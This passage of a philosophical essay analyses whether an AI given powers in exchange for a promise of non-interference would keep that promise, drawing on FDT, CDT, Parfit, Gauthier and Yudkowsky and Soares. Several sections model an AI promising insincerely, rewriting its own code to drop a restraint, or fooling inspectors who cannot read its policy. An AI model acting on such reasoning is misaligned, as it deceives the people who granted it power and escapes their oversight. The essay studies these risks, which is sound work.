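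The first farmer would do best by giving a sincere assurance and then breaking it. Gauthier points out that he cannot choose this as a single course of action, because giving a sincere assurance involves intending to keep it. He also cannot plan to act on the reasons for cheating when the time comes, because he would know about that plan now and his assurance would not be sincere. The best course he can choose as a whole is to give the assurance and honour it. So Gauthier judges a way of deliberating by how well the agent's life goes when she uses it, counting both the acts it makes possible and the acts it selects.

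He thinks an agent should honour an assurance if, but only if, when the time comes, she expects to end up better off than if she had never given it. Someone who offers $100 for an object the seller would have sold for $50 should still pay the $100 if the object is worth more than that to her. Someone who carelessly promises to meet a friend on the day she needs to prepare for an important interview may stay at home.

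By this test, the hitchhiker should pay, since without his promise he would be dead. The AI should also keep its promise, since without it the AI would have no powers, the other 100 units would not exist, and the disease would have spread through the region anyway. In counterfactual mugging, however, a person who agreed to Omega's bet and lost the toss may refuse to pay, because paying would leave her $100 worse off than if she had never agreed. This fits most people's intuitions, but it leaves Gauthier with a problem, because an agent who will back out of every bet she loses cannot sincerely enter one, however good the odds.

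In a footnote, Gauthier excludes agents whose aim is simply that the world go as well as possible. Fully informed agents who shared that aim would agree about which outcomes were better, and he is interested in people who disagree. A welfare-maximizing AI has this aim, but the region's people do not, so the AI still faces the farmer's problem.

The philosopher Edward McClennen defended "resolute choice" in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). A "sophisticated" chooser foresees that she will abandon the best plan, so she settles for a worse one or gives something up to bind herself to the best one. A resolute chooser adopts the best plan and carries it out because she adopted it. She ends up better off, and McClennen took this as a reason to think her later acts rational. She resembles an updateless agent, except that an updateless agent also follows plans it never made but would have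 made.

Gauthier's early argument began with the ordinary theory that an act is rational if it is best for the agent. On that theory, people should adopt Gauthier's view, since they will do better if they believe it. Parfit reports Shelly Kagan's objection that if the ordinary theory is true, Gauthier's view is false, because the two conflict. If the ordinary theory is false, its support for adopting Gauthier's view does not matter. Gauthier later dropped the ordinary theory as a premise, but Parfit thought the remaining argument still confused a useful belief with a true one. If a demon rewarded people for believing that only someone called Bertie in a pink bow tie can act rationally, the belief would be useful but still false.

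### Does doing better show that paying is rational?

Yudkowsky and Soares defend functional decision theory (FDT) mainly by pointing to its success. They suggest that any parent would be glad to hear that their daughter followed FDT, because she would get more of what she wanted. They find it strange to call another theory correct if parents would have to hide the textbooks from her. They also argue that an agent following evidential decision theory would pay for a blindfold before facing transparent boxes, to avoid seeing the million. They think a rational agent should not have to pay to avoid free information.

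Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who refereed their paper for a journal, disagrees. Schwarz (2018), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, imagines someone who can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 once, and who will never be in such a situation again. An FDT agent refuses to pay, because blackmailers rarely bother people who refuse. Schwarz thinks this is insane, because the blackmailer has already made his demand and avoiding blackmail is no longer an option. An AI that already has its powers could make the same argument for breaking its promise. Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its judgement from premises the other accepts.

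He also denies that FDT agents clearly do better. Among people already facing the blackmailer, those who pay do far better. Those who refuse may do better over their whole lives because they get blackmailed less often, but even that depends on the environment, since somebody might set out to punish FDT agents.

Yudkowsky and Soares have an answer to the last point. A predictor could reward only agents who choose whichever option comes first in the alphabet, and nobody would conclude that this is a good way to choose. They call such problems unfair because the reward depends on how the agent reaches its decision. In Newcomb's problem, the reward depends only on what the predictor expects the agent to do, so an agent of any kind can get the million by predictably taking one box. The region case is also fair, because the people there care whether the AI will stay out, not which theory it follows.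 But this leaves open whether to compare agents over their whole lives, which favours paying, or only those who have already reached town, which favours refusing. The argument from success therefore cannot settle the matter without assuming part of the answer.

In one of Schwarz's cases, a man knows that having children would make him miserable. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT had recommended against children, the man would probably never have been born, and he would rather exist in misery than not exist. So FDT recommends that he have children, and he is miserable, while people who follow CDT stay childless and do better. A reader of Schwarz's post replied that the story requires an endless line of fathers who all reasoned this way. Schwarz answered that he never assumed the father's choice was certain to match the son's, so the line could have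 started with a man who chose differently. The example counts against FDT. Updateless CDT, which like FDT recommends that the hitchhiker pay, avoids the objection because the son's policy has no effect on what his father did.

### The bomb

William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) proposes a principle called Guaranteed Payoffs, which says that an agent who knows exactly what each option will give her should take the best one. He then describes a case in which an agent following functional decision theory (FDT) violates this principle. You are the last person in the universe, and you must take one of two open boxes. The right box costs $100. The left box contains a bomb that will burn you slowly to death. A predictor, now dead, put the bomb there because a simulation of you took the right box, and she left a note telling you this. She is wrong only once in a trillion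 trillion predictions. If she had expected you to take the left box, she would have left it empty, and taking it would have been free.

An FDT agent takes the left-hand box and burns. Before the prediction, a policy of taking the left-hand box has a $10^{-24}$ chance of burning the agent, while a policy of taking the right-hand box costs $100 almost every time. Left is the better policy unless burning to death is worse than losing $10^{26}$ dollars.

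Abram Demski, a researcher who works on updateless theories, replied to the essay by comparing the person facing the bomb to a gambler who took a bet at a trillion trillion to one, lost, and now complains that it was a bad bet. He argues that a decision problem has to include an account of how agents get into it, and that they should use the probabilities in that account. MacAskill objects that someone judging by her prior would eat an avocado sandwich even after discovering that she prefers hummus. Demski answers that the best policy by her prior is to eat whichever sandwich she turns out to prefer.

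Demski claims only that going left is best by a coherent standard, whether or not people accept that standard. He is right, but the person looking at the bomb can still ask why she should care about that standard. MacAskill's principle, Guaranteed Payoffs, also has a drawback. Once in town, the hitchhiker knows exactly what he will get if he pays and if he refuses, so anyone who accepts the principle has to say that he should keep the money.

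The bomb case is a weaker objection to keeping a promise than to FDT in general. In that case, the person burns because the predictor made an extremely rare error, while her policy has brought her no identifiable benefit. The AI has its powers because the region's people correctly predicted its policy, and it had a one-in-ten chance of finding serious suffering there.

MacAskill raises another objection that may matter more in practice, which is that a predictor does not need to run anything like the agent's algorithm. She might know only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two. FDT treats that as a mere correlation, so the agent takes both boxes. MacAskill also doubts that there is always a fact about whether two machines run the same algorithm. If a foreign calculator prints a minus sign wherever ours prints none, whether it computes the same sums depends on what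 the sign means in that country.

Demski accepts that defining these dependencies is a serious problem. He argues that CDT also needs someone to supply the causal structure, and that an agent's view of the dependencies may be subjective, like its probabilities. He adds that taking both boxes may be the right choice when a predictor uses such crude methods. This would be bad for the region, because if its people trusted the AI only because earlier AIs had behaved well, an FDT agent might conclude that their trust did not depend on its own policy, and break the promise.

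### Right acts and good ways of deciding

MacAskill thinks much of the dispute comes from confusing a criterion of rightness, which defines which acts are right, with a decision procedure, which an agent follows when choosing. For example, a utilitarian may hold that an act is right if it produces the most wellbeing, and also think that people produce more wellbeing by almost never lying than by calculating each time. The first is a criterion and the rule against lying is a procedure. In his reading, Yudkowsky and Soares mostly argue that FDT is a good procedure for an agent to run, while academic philosophers put forward CDT as a criterion for which acts are right.

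MacAskill prefers what he calls Global CDT, which judges acts, characters and rules alike by their expected causal results. On this view, refusing to pay in town is the right act, even though it is best to be the sort of person who pays. Demski replies that a theory should not need to separate the act from the character. A CDT agent choosing a procedure for later problems would often choose FDT over CDT, while an FDT agent would choose FDT again.

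The disagreement changes little for a designer. Suppose the AI does not exist yet and the region's people will inspect it before they consent. A designer who believes in CDT has a causal reason to build an AI that keeps its promise, because building it that way will cause them to consent. She has this reason even if she thinks every later act of staying out is irrational.

Schwarz suggests a different design. A blackmail victim who follows causal decision theory (CDT) will refuse to pay if he has enough pride, because he would rather be ruined along with the blackmailer. Similarly, a designer could build an AI that follows CDT but puts a high value on keeping its word. This avoids the dispute about rationality, but it has the same drawbacks as Pettit's suggestion that promise-keeping is good in itself.

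The disagreement matters much more to an AI reconsidering its promise. If it accepts CDT as the criterion of rightness, it will see its restraint as a mistake, because it already has the benefit of the bargain. Parfit argues that when a disposition becomes disastrous, it is rational to try to lose it. A person may find that hard, but an AI might be able to edit its code or hand the decision to another system without the disposition. The designer would therefore have to build a disposition that a very capable AI could not remove, even though it would have good reason to. An AI that thinks keeping the promise is rational would not have this reason to remove the disposition.

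Training the AI to believe that Gauthier or Yudkowsky and Soares are right might not be enough. Parfit considers the human version, in which people who cannot become trustworthy in any other way persuade themselves that keeping promises is always rational. He says that this belief might be no more than a useful illusion. An AI that is better at philosophy than its designers might recognize it as one, possibly after the handover.

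### A causal agent that rewrites itself

A CDT agent can rewrite itself before people examine it, without waiting for a designer to do so. Soares and Fallenstein pointed out that this makes it reliable only towards people who make their predictions after the rewrite.

Suppose experts study the AI in March and report that it will stay out of the region, and the people decide to rely on that report. In June, before they have formally consented, the AI rewrites itself. Binding itself to stay out would gain it nothing, because the people's decision rests on what the experts saw in March, and would lose the one-in-ten chance of adding 20 units, worth 2 on average. So it gives itself a program that keeps promises to everyone who examines it from June onwards, but interferes in this region when suffering appears. If the experts were returning in July and the people were going to wait for them, binding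 itself would be the better choice, because 100 units would be at stake against 2.

Yudkowsky and Soares regard this as a serious fault in CDT. They think a theory that advises agents to stop using it as soon as they can is a poor candidate for the correct theory of rational choice. They report that some causal theorists, including James Joyce, accept the inconsistency and call it rational. Joyce's position is coherent, but the June date in the example matters only because the AI happened to rewrite itself that day. People dealing with such an AI would need to know when it last rewrote itself and whether their evidence about it is more recent.

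### Could the AI be inside the forecast?

A CDT agent may follow the better policy if it believes it might be in a simulation. Suppose Newcomb's predictor forecasts the agent's choice by simulating the agent, who cannot tell whether it is real or simulated. If it is simulated, taking one box causes the predictor to put a million dollars in the real box. If it is real, taking one box loses $1,000. With a 50% chance of each, taking one box is worth $499,500 more on average than taking both, so a CDT agent takes one box.

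*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) examines how far this works. It considers a predictor who is right only 75% of the time. She can get that accuracy by tossing a coin to decide whether to simulate the agent or fill the box at random. The agent then estimates the probability that it is the simulation using a rule called thirding, which counts the expected number of copies in each position and gives one third. Cooper and colleagues extend this rule to cases where the forecast depends on the agent's policy in more complicated ways. If the dependence is smooth enough, CDT always allows the policy that is best ex ante, though it may also allow others.

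Their method can fail when the dependence jumps suddenly. This might happen if the region's people agree only when the AI is at least 95% likely to stay out.

In the simple version of the region case, a CDT agent keeps its promise to stay out. Suppose the humans forecast the AI's behavior by running one simulation in which it sees the disease. Staying out gains 100 units in the simulation, by securing the agreement, and loses 20 in reality. A CDT agent therefore stays out if it thinks the probability that it is in the simulation is more than one in six. The humans always run the simulation, but the real AI meets the disease only one time in ten, so thirding puts that probability at 10/11.

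The method also suits a welfare maximizer better than a selfish agent. A comment on MacAskill's essay points out that a selfish agent would think its choice didn't matter if it were a simulation about to end. A simulated hitchhiker gains nothing when the driver rescues the real one. A welfare maximizer would care about the 100 units even if it were simulated.

But the AI has to believe that it may be inside a forecast of its own behaviour. Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent should perhaps identify with any prediction that is bound to match its behaviour, even if nobody runs a detailed simulation. That is hard to accept when the forecast is an official's opinion based on some test results. Schwarz answered a reader's related argument about blackmail by saying that he was sure he was real and that nothing he did could make him hypothetical. An AI that had been running hospitals and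 power stations for years could say the same.

### Other people bear the cost

The hitchhiker pays for his own rescue with his own money, but when the AI keeps its promise, other people go on suffering from a curable disease. A welfare maximizer gives this difference no weight, so if staying out was the best policy before, it still is. But the difference means that our intuition about the hitchhiker gives much less support to the AI's restraint. Suppose the only cash he can get belongs to a sick friend, who asked him to buy medicine with it. Many people who think he should pay the driver would hesitate here, because he promised her only his own money and the friend never agreed to pay her.

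A hitchhiker who refuses to pay betrays his rescuer only to keep his own money. In the region, the AI would also betray people who trusted it if it broke its promise, but keeping the promise means abandoning people who are ill.

In Parfit's robbery, the drugged father also harms others, because he beats his children. But the drug protects them from a robber who might have killed them, which is a large part of why taking it seems justified. The region's patients may get no such benefit, because most of the 100 units go to people elsewhere. The AI can reply that without the promise it would never have had the power to cure anyone, and they would have been just as ill. It is failing to help them, which most people consider less serious than harming them. It could not give this reply if its own factories had caused the disease.

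It also matters whether the patient consented to the agreement. A patient who voted for it, knowing that she might one day need help the AI would not give, is in much the same position as the hitchhiker, because she accepted a risk in return for self-government. A patient who voted against it, or who was born afterwards, did not agree to that exchange. Gauthier's argument gives the AI a reason to honour its agreement with the region, but it does not show that the region was entitled to give up such a patient's cure.

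## When would a welfare maximizer choose a policy of non-interference?

If keeping the promise denies a cure to a patient who never agreed to the bargain, a welfare maximizer treats her loss like any other harm and weighs it against all the promise's benefits. An updateless AI compares whole policies in this way, and it may still find that a policy of breaking the promise would produce more welfare.

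A small model shows when each policy comes out ahead. It is an invented illustration, not a result from the literature. Let $B$ be the welfare gained if humans accept the AI's promise, compared with what happens if they refuse. Let $G$ be the extra welfare that the AI expects, before the handover, from interfering later whenever that looks better. The trust rate is the probability that humans accept the promise, given the policy the AI in fact has. Call it $r_1$ for an AI that would keep the promise and $r_0$ for one that would break it. The policy of keeping is worth $r_1B$ and the policy of breaking is worth $r_0(B+G)$, so keeping is better when

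$$r_1B>r_0(B+G),\qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad G<\left(\frac{r_1}{r_0}-1\right)B.$$

Suppose that $B$ is 100 and that people accept a keeper's promise 90% of the time. Keeping is then worth 90, and the comparison depends on how often people accept a breaker's promise:

| Trust rate for a breaker ($r_0$) | Value of breaking | Keeping is better when |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | $30+0.3G$ | $G$ is below 200 |
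| 0.8 | $80+0.8G$ | $G$ is below 12.5 |
| 0.9 | $90+0.9G$ | never, if $G$ is positive |

If people turn away most breakers, the AI will give up expected gains of up to twice the value of the bargain to be trusted. If they treat breakers and keepers alike, it loses nothing by planning to cheat. The earlier version of the region case assumed perfect forecasts, with $r_1=1$ and $r_0=0$, so a breaker got nothing however large $G$ was. $G$ in that case was 2, from a one-in-ten chance of gaining 20. With $r_1$ at 0.9 and the same $G$, an AI would keep its promise as long as people accepted fewer than about 88% of breakers.

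The threshold depends on the ratio of the two trust rates. It would still be 200 if very suspicious people accepted 3% of keepers and 1% of breakers, although neither policy would be worth much. The AI has equally little reason to keep its word whether people trust everyone or no one. How humans could learn enough to tell keepers from breakers is a separate problem.

Parfit's hitchhiker fits the same formula. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, $B$ is $999,000, $G$ is the $1,000 fare, and the driver's accuracy $p$ gives trust rates of $p$ for a payer and $1-p$ for a non-payer. The hitchhiker knows in advance exactly what keeping his word will cost, whereas $G$ in the region case is an average over widely differing futures.

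$B$ shrinks if the AI can get what it wants without anyone's consent. Suppose it could produce 95 of the 100 units anyway, by making deals elsewhere or taking control. It would then lose only 5 units if people refused, and with trust rates of 0.9 and 0.3 it would keep the promise only if $G$ were below 10. So people have the most bargaining power while the AI still needs something from them.

When the comparison favours keeping the promise, a welfare maximizer must make it. *A plethora of promises — or none at all* treats this as a problem for utilitarians who explain the duty to keep promises by the assurance that promises give, because making a promise seems optional and their account makes it a duty. The more worrying consequence for the region's people is that the AI has an equally strong duty to promise insincerely when the comparison favours breaking the promise.

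### Astronomical stakes

Because the threshold is a multiple of $B$, the AI prefers to break its promise when $G is large enough, unless people never accept a breaker. If $G$ is a million times $B$ and people accept 90% of keepers, the AI prefers to keep its word only if people accept fewer than one breaker in a million.

$G$ could be that large if the AI could fill the region with beings that get far more welfare from its resources than the present inhabitants do, or if the protected domain included humanity's say over what happens to other stars. The AI need not think such an opportunity likely. A one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a use for the domain worth 1,000,000 units adds 1,000 to $G$, which is five times the limit when $r_0$ is 0.3.

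Updateless reasoning does not help here, because the AI judges breaking the promise to be the better policy both before and after the handover. It promises insincerely, takes the powers if people believe it, and later interferes. People who know the AI's values can work this out too. Unless they can also see which policy it has, they will expect a breach and refuse the handover, even if the AI would in fact keep its promise.

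Large stakes can also make a promise easier to keep, if they are what the AI gains from the bargain. In Bostrom's proposal, the AI gets the accessible universe apart from the Milky Way. Suppose this is worth a million times as much as the Milky Way, and the AI can have it only with human consent. Then $G$ is a millionth of $B$, and $r_1$ has to exceed $r_0$ by only one part in a million. After the handover, a maximizer that reconsidered would still be tempted to turn the Milky Way into hedonium, but an updateless one would keep to the policy it had already chosen. This works only if humans can withhold the other galaxies. If the AI can take them without asking, $B$ is close to zero and the promise is worth nothing to it.

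### Ignoring both the trust and the cost

When the AI finds the disease, it already knows that people have accepted its promise, which is like the hitchhiker's rescue. It also knows that this region is one of the unlucky ones, which is like Omega's coin landing heads.

Separating the two shows that the AI may have to disregard both. Suppose $r_1$ is 0.9, $r_0$ is 0.8, the suffering had a one-in-ten chance of appearing, relieving it gains 20, and people's trust does not depend on whether it will appear.

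| What the AI takes into account | Value of keeping | Value of breaking | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither fact | 90 | 81.6 | keep |
| Only that people accepted | 100 | 102 | break |
| Only that the suffering appeared | 90 | 96 | break |
| Both facts | 100 | 120 | break |

An AI could accept everything updateless theorists say about the hitchhiker and still break this promise. It would agree that people's trust depends on its policy, but it would compare policies for a world in which the suffering is certain, and in that world breaking the promise is worth the extra risk of refusal.

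With $r_0$ at 0.3, an AI of this kind would stay out unless interference gained more than 200. An AI that also disregarded the fact that the suffering had appeared would stay out until the gain passed 2,000, because a one-in-ten chance of 2,000 has an expected value of 200. If the chance had been one in a thousand, it would stay out until the gain passed 200,000, two thousand times the value of the whole bargain. The rarer a disaster is, the less it adds to $G$, and so the worse it can be without changing the policy. An exception for extreme harm might avoid this result, though exceptions have their own difficulties.

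Someone who would pay the driver but not Omega could reasonably accept only part of the updateless argument. On that view, the AI must not treat the people's trust as settled, but it may consider how much suffering there turned out to be, since its policy had no influence on that. This position is coherent and less harsh than the fully updateless one, but it gives the region a weaker promise, which fails in exactly the cases where outsiders most want to interfere.

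### Why promises between act-utilitarians give no assurance

The model assumes that a welfare maximizer can be a keeper. An act-utilitarian, who judges each act separately by its consequences, cannot be a keeper in the region case, because interfering always does more good after the handover. D. H. Hodgson argued in his 1967 book *Consequences of Utilitarianism* that promises would be useless in a society of perfect act-utilitarians, even where nobody was tempted to break them.

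Hodgson concluded that people who applied act-utilitarianism without mistakes would probably do worse than people who followed more specific moral rules. He argued that promising becomes circular for a maximizer, which has reason to keep a promise only if the other party already expects it to, while the other party can expect that only if the maximizer has such a reason. As MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics Handout 15* explains, the same circularity undermines ordinary statements, which pass on information only if listeners expect speakers to be truthful.

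The philosopher Peter Singer replied that a speaker has reason to tell the truth even with only a 50% chance of being believed. He argued that a statement can be true in one way but false in many, so a truth is more likely to lead the listener to the right act. The MIT handout objects that some questions have only two possible answers, such as whether a late train runs on Monday evenings. The question for the region's people, whether the AI will stay out, also has only two.

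David Lewis gave a more general answer in a three-page 1972 paper. In the abstract on PhilArchive, he objects that Hodgson tacitly lets his utilitarians reason only from the facts stipulated in the example. Real agents know other facts too. The region's people may have studied the AI's workings or watched it deal with others, which could give them a reason, independent of the circle, to expect it to keep its promise.

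Lewis's reply succeeds where both parties want the same thing. If two people only want to meet at the same place, then once each expects the other to tell the truth, neither gains by lying. In the region, however, the people's trust gives an act-utilitarian AI a reason to cheat. Once it learned that they trusted it, it would accept the powers and cure the disease by force. J. L. Mackie, another critic of Hodgson, held that promising would have only a limited role among act-utilitarians, because its normal function is to help people with divergent purposes reach a compromise. That is a fair defence of a society whose members all want the same outcome, but it does little to help people who want to govern themselves and are dealing with an AI that wants the most welfare.

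Singer also suggested treating a promise as a truthful report of what the speaker expects to do. The AI would tell the region that it will stay out as long as doing so has the best consequences, counting the harm of disappointing people, and that it expects this to remain the case. MIT OpenCourseWare's handout points out that this is closer to a prediction than a promise. The region's people would also learn from the report that the AI intends to stay out nine times in ten and interfere the tenth, which is the policy they refused to accept.

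Singer also replies that promise-keeping is a useful practice, which each kept promise helps to sustain. An objection in the handout is that one breach does little damage to a practice. Hodgson thought that act-utilitarians could develop a habit of keeping promises, and might have good reason to, but only by resolving not to apply their principle to those acts, which would mean partly giving it up.

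An updateless AI still ranks outcomes only by welfare, but it does not choose the best act at each moment. Hayward (2023) argues in *Doing Our “Best”?* that an agent can hold the first commitment without the second. In his example, a young altruist named Henry wants to work for political reform. An advice organization tells him that reform needs many people and is unlikely to succeed, so he will do more good by earning money and giving it away. Henry then notices that his talented friends got the same advice, and that reform is unlikely largely because they all took it. Each of them chose the best act available, but together they produced a worse result than they could have.

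Hayward uses Henry's case to answer the traditional complaint that it is "rule worship" to follow a rule when breaking it would do more good. The complaint assumes that the reasons with the best results always favour the best individual act, and Henry's case suggests that this is false. An AI that stays out of the region could defend itself in the same way. But Hayward's argument only partly supports this defence. He thinks that reasoning collectively is better for Henry only if his friends will do so too, so Henry's choice still depends on what he expects to achieve from now on. After the handover, the AI can expect no further results from the region's cooperation.

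The updateless AI can escape Hodgson's circle without a prior expectation that it will keep its word if people's acceptance depends on its policy, making $r_1$ sufficiently higher than $r_0$. It then has reason to be a keeper, and people who examine it will find that it is one. If people decide without regard to its policy, a milder form of the circle returns. The AI has no reason to be a keeper, and people who expect this have no reason to spend effort checking.

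### What restraint buys besides consent

Restraint secures consent in the region example, while in Kydland and Prescott's flood-plain example it leads the people who might need rescuing to make better decisions. If the government could credibly refuse to protect houses on the plain, nobody would move there, so the government would save the cost of the dams and never have to leave anyone to the flood.

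This makes the flood plain an easier case than the region. Credible restraint by the government prevents the emergency in which restraint would be painful, at least if everyone hears of the rule and has somewhere else to live. In the region, the disease appears one time in ten whatever the AI's policy is, so an AI with a policy of staying out will sometimes have to let the disease do its full harm.

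The economist James Buchanan described a related problem in his 1975 essay *The Samaritan's Dilemma*. A helper cares about someone who can work or rely on aid. The helper would rather he worked, but would also rather help him than leave him in need. The recipient knows this and stops working. The helper would do better if he could refuse, but his kindness makes a refusal hard to believe.

The region's officials could put the AI in the helper's position. Suppose a good network of clinics would produce 10 units of welfare. If the officials let the clinics decay, welfare is 6 if the AI steps in and 0 if nobody does. The officials would prefer to spend the money on something else, provided the AI will cover for them. An AI that decides at each moment always steps in, so welfare ends up at 6. If the officials knew the AI would stay out, they would maintain the clinics and welfare would be 10.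 The 4 extra units belong in $B$, along with the value of the region's consent.

How much this adds depends on what people can do for themselves. If the clinics could not treat the disease however well the officials ran them, the AI would gain nothing by refusing to help. The gain is also small if a rescue is nearly as good as prevention. Dams are expensive, but a very capable AI might cure a disease for almost nothing, and then a welfare maximizer would see little harm in letting people depend on it. The argument is also strongest when the person who neglects a danger is the one who suffers from it. In the region, the officials neglect the clinics but the patients get ill, so the officials will respond to the prospect of no rescue only if they care about the patients or have to answer to them.

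### When a causal agent would hold back too

In all these cases, a CDT agent interferes once the other party has acted. An AI may also hold back because it would lose something later by interfering. That reason also applies to a CDT agent, so examples of this kind of restraint are not evidence that updateless reasoning works.

Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, models an AI that gives no weight to human welfare. It wants zinc to make paperclips, and humans own the zinc. If humans can punish theft at less cost than the theft itself would do them, the AI trades. If it is too strong to punish but humans can move to the territory of a rival AI, it takes less so that they stay. Thompson then supposes that humans are trapped with a single AI. It can seize everything now for a gain of $S$ and get only $s$ in each later period, because people who have lost everything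 produce little. Or it can tax them and get $T$ every period. With $\delta$ as the weight it puts on each period relative to the one before, it prefers to tax when

$$\delta(S-s)\geq S-T.$$

With invented values of 100 for $S$, 40 for $T$ and 10 for $s$, the AI taxes if $\delta$ is at least two-thirds. Thompson expects a digital mind with no natural lifespan to be patient enough to tax. He adds that it might "tie its own hands" with a fixed tax schedule or a cap on its share, because people who know what they will keep have reason to produce more.

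A cap of this kind looks much like a non-interference commitment, but the AI keeps to it for the sake of zinc that people have not yet mined, and has no reason to continue once it expects no more from them. The model also assumes that $s$ is smaller than $T$. If machines could run the mines as well as people do, the AI would get more by seizing the mines than by taxing, however patient it was. Thompson argues that an AI would gain by leaving mundane production to humans because it would have better uses for its computing power. That may show that the AI does better by trading with people than by ignoring them, but it does not show that leaving them their land and energy is better than taking both.

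The region's people could still borrow an idea from Thompson's last case, in which the AI has only one chance to take anything. The humans in that case produce barely enough for themselves until the AI pays in advance, because it cannot steal what they have not made. The region could similarly release the AI's powers in ten instalments worth 10 units each. A CDT agent that found 20 units of preventable suffering after the fourth instalment would stay out, because interfering would forfeit the remaining 60. But if everyone knows which instalment is the last, the people should withhold it, because nothing would restrain the AI afterwards. The ninth then becomes the last, and the same reasoning applies to it. The people could avoid this problem by keeping the powers permanently revocable, if that were possible with an AI this capable.

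An AI that aims at human power instead of welfare might want to bind itself for the sake of the people it deals with. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) proposes such an AI and measures a person's power by how many different goals she could attain and how reliably. Someone who is certain to attain whichever of $k$ goals she chooses has $\log_2 k$ bits of power, so doubling the number of goals adds one bit. The AI has reason to make binding commitments because people can attain more of their goals when they know how it will react.

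They prove this for an extreme case with one perfectly rational human, who thinks the AI might take any action it has not ruled out. If the AI can commit to any definite policy, and none of her possible goals concern whether it makes such a commitment, committing works at least as well for the AI as not committing, and usually better. It picks the policy that would have maximized human power without any commitment. It therefore promises to do what it would have done anyway, and it gains because she now knows what it will do. A promise of non-interference is harder for a welfare maximizer to make, because it would interfere if it had made no promise.

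An earlier version of the approach, in Heitzig and Potham's *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), had the AI assume that people always expect it to take the worst action it has not ruled out. They say they chose this assumption to encourage commitments, not because it is realistic. The AI's readiness to bind itself therefore depends partly on how they model people, and the proofs concern small idealized situations.

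A wish to make commitments also doesn't settle which ones the AI would make. A serious illness takes away a patient's power to pursue almost anything, and Heitzig and Potham give heavy weight to people with little power. If their parameter for inequality aversion is set at 3, no increase in the power of seven people who have one bit each can make up for another person losing her only bit. An AI with this aim might well want to cure the region's patients over the objections of their officials, and it would then have no reason to commit to staying away. If it had already promised to stay away in exchange for its powers, it would be tempted to break that promise, as a welfare maximizer would, though it measures good differently.

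## Can humans tell whether an AI would keep its promise?

If the region's people cannot tell an AI that would keep its promise from one that would break it, they do not know what the AI will do. Their ignorance also removes an updateless AI's reason to keep its promise, because they would have given the same consent to an AI that would break it.

### Promises to people who would accept anyway

Nate Soares thinks people often mistake agents that follow FDT or similar theories for friendly ones. In Newcomb's problem, an FDT agent leaves the $1,000 behind because the predictor's decision depends on what the agent will do. If someone had filled the boxes without predicting anything, the agent would take both.

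The twins' dilemma is a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. An FDT agent cooperates with its twin because their choices match. Soares points out that the same agent would defect against a rock with the word "cooperate" written on it, since its choice can't affect the rock's move.

He thinks humans who accept an AI's promise on a guess are in the same position as the rock. Suppose a woman alone decides whether to release a paperclip maximizer, which promises her half the universe. She studies its code, does not fully understand it, and puts the chance that it will keep its word at 50%. Her expected share is then a quarter of the universe, more than she expects from the next AI, so she releases it. Much later, the AI considers whether she would have decided differently if it had been going to betray her. She would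 not have, because a treacherous AI that looked the same to her would also have got 50%, so the AI keeps the whole universe.

Inspectors can approve promise-keeping AIs more often than promise-breaking ones without being able to tell whether a particular AI would keep its promise. Suppose they approve 90% of AIs that would keep their promises and 30% of those that would break them, but only because they favour a company whose AIs usually keep their word. An AI from that company could become a promise-breaker without lowering its chance of approval, so in the trust-rate comparison, its approval rate is the same whether it would keep its promise or break it.

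An AI may not know in advance how well people can read it. As an invented example, suppose it thinks there is a 50% chance that the region's people can read its policy perfectly. If they can, they accept only an AI that will keep its promise to them; otherwise, they accept any AI 90% of the time. The bargain is worth 100, and the AI expects to gain another 20 by interfering later.

| Policy | Expected value |
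|---|---|
| Always keep the promise | 95 |
| Always break it | 54 |
| Keep it only if the people could have caught a breaker | 104 |

The AI's best policy is to keep its promise only to people who can tell whether it would. This requires the AI to work out afterwards whether the people it dealt with could tell, and Soares expects a superintelligence to manage that by studying how they made their decision. He thinks it could become sure enough that they couldn't tell to refuse them even a single star system, roughly a $10^{-24}$ share of what it could reach. If he is right, asking for very little does not help much. An AI might spare the Milky Way for a one-in-a-million difference between how often people trust honest and dishonest AIs, but not if it can establish that there was no difference. Soares admits that he is guessing how sure the AI could become.

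### The used-car market

In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares consider a young AI that does not care what humans want and that humans could still shut down. They ask whether humans could let it grow into a superintelligence in return for a good share of the universe.

Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a case in which humans and an AI would both gain from a deal that the AI kept. A reckless developer is two months from building a second AI, which would wipe out humanity and destroy the first AI too. Yudkowsky and Soares even suppose that the first AI can bind itself to the deal. But the humans would still not know whether it had done so, or whether it was lying or wrong about what it would do once it was far more intelligent.

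They compare the humans to someone buying a used car. A working car is worth $10,000 to her, a broken one is worth nothing, and the price is $8,000, so she should buy if the chance that the car works is better than 80%. But the dealers know more than she does, and they can tell whether she knows anything about cars. A dealer who shows working cars to mechanics will show her the broken ones. Her only remedy is to learn to tell working cars from broken ones. Hearing more assurances or reflecting that she badly needs a car does not help her.

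The AI could offer the humans tools for examining its mind, but they would have no way to check the tools. The AI may be wrong about how it will act in the future if it is not yet very intelligent, and it may be able to fool the humans if it is.

Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that an AI would keep its word out of honour. They argue that humans evolved a general dislike of cheating because reputation mattered in small groups, and because this dislike was easier for evolution to produce than a talent for cheating only when it was safe. They expect AI training to take different shortcuts from evolution. They add that people have often broken their word after becoming much stronger than the other side, as when European colonists broke treaties with Native American nations that could no longer resist. These arguments are a reason not to assume that an AI has a sense of honour, but they do not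 show that designers could never give it one.

### How FairBot works

Agents that can read each other can do much better. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) studied programs that play the game once after seeing each other's source code. The simplest program that cooperates safely does so only with an exact copy of itself. It would defect against a program that behaved identically but was written in a different programming language.

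Their program FairBot instead cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. The proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for whole numbers that can also express statements about programs. If those axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so no opponent can exploit it.

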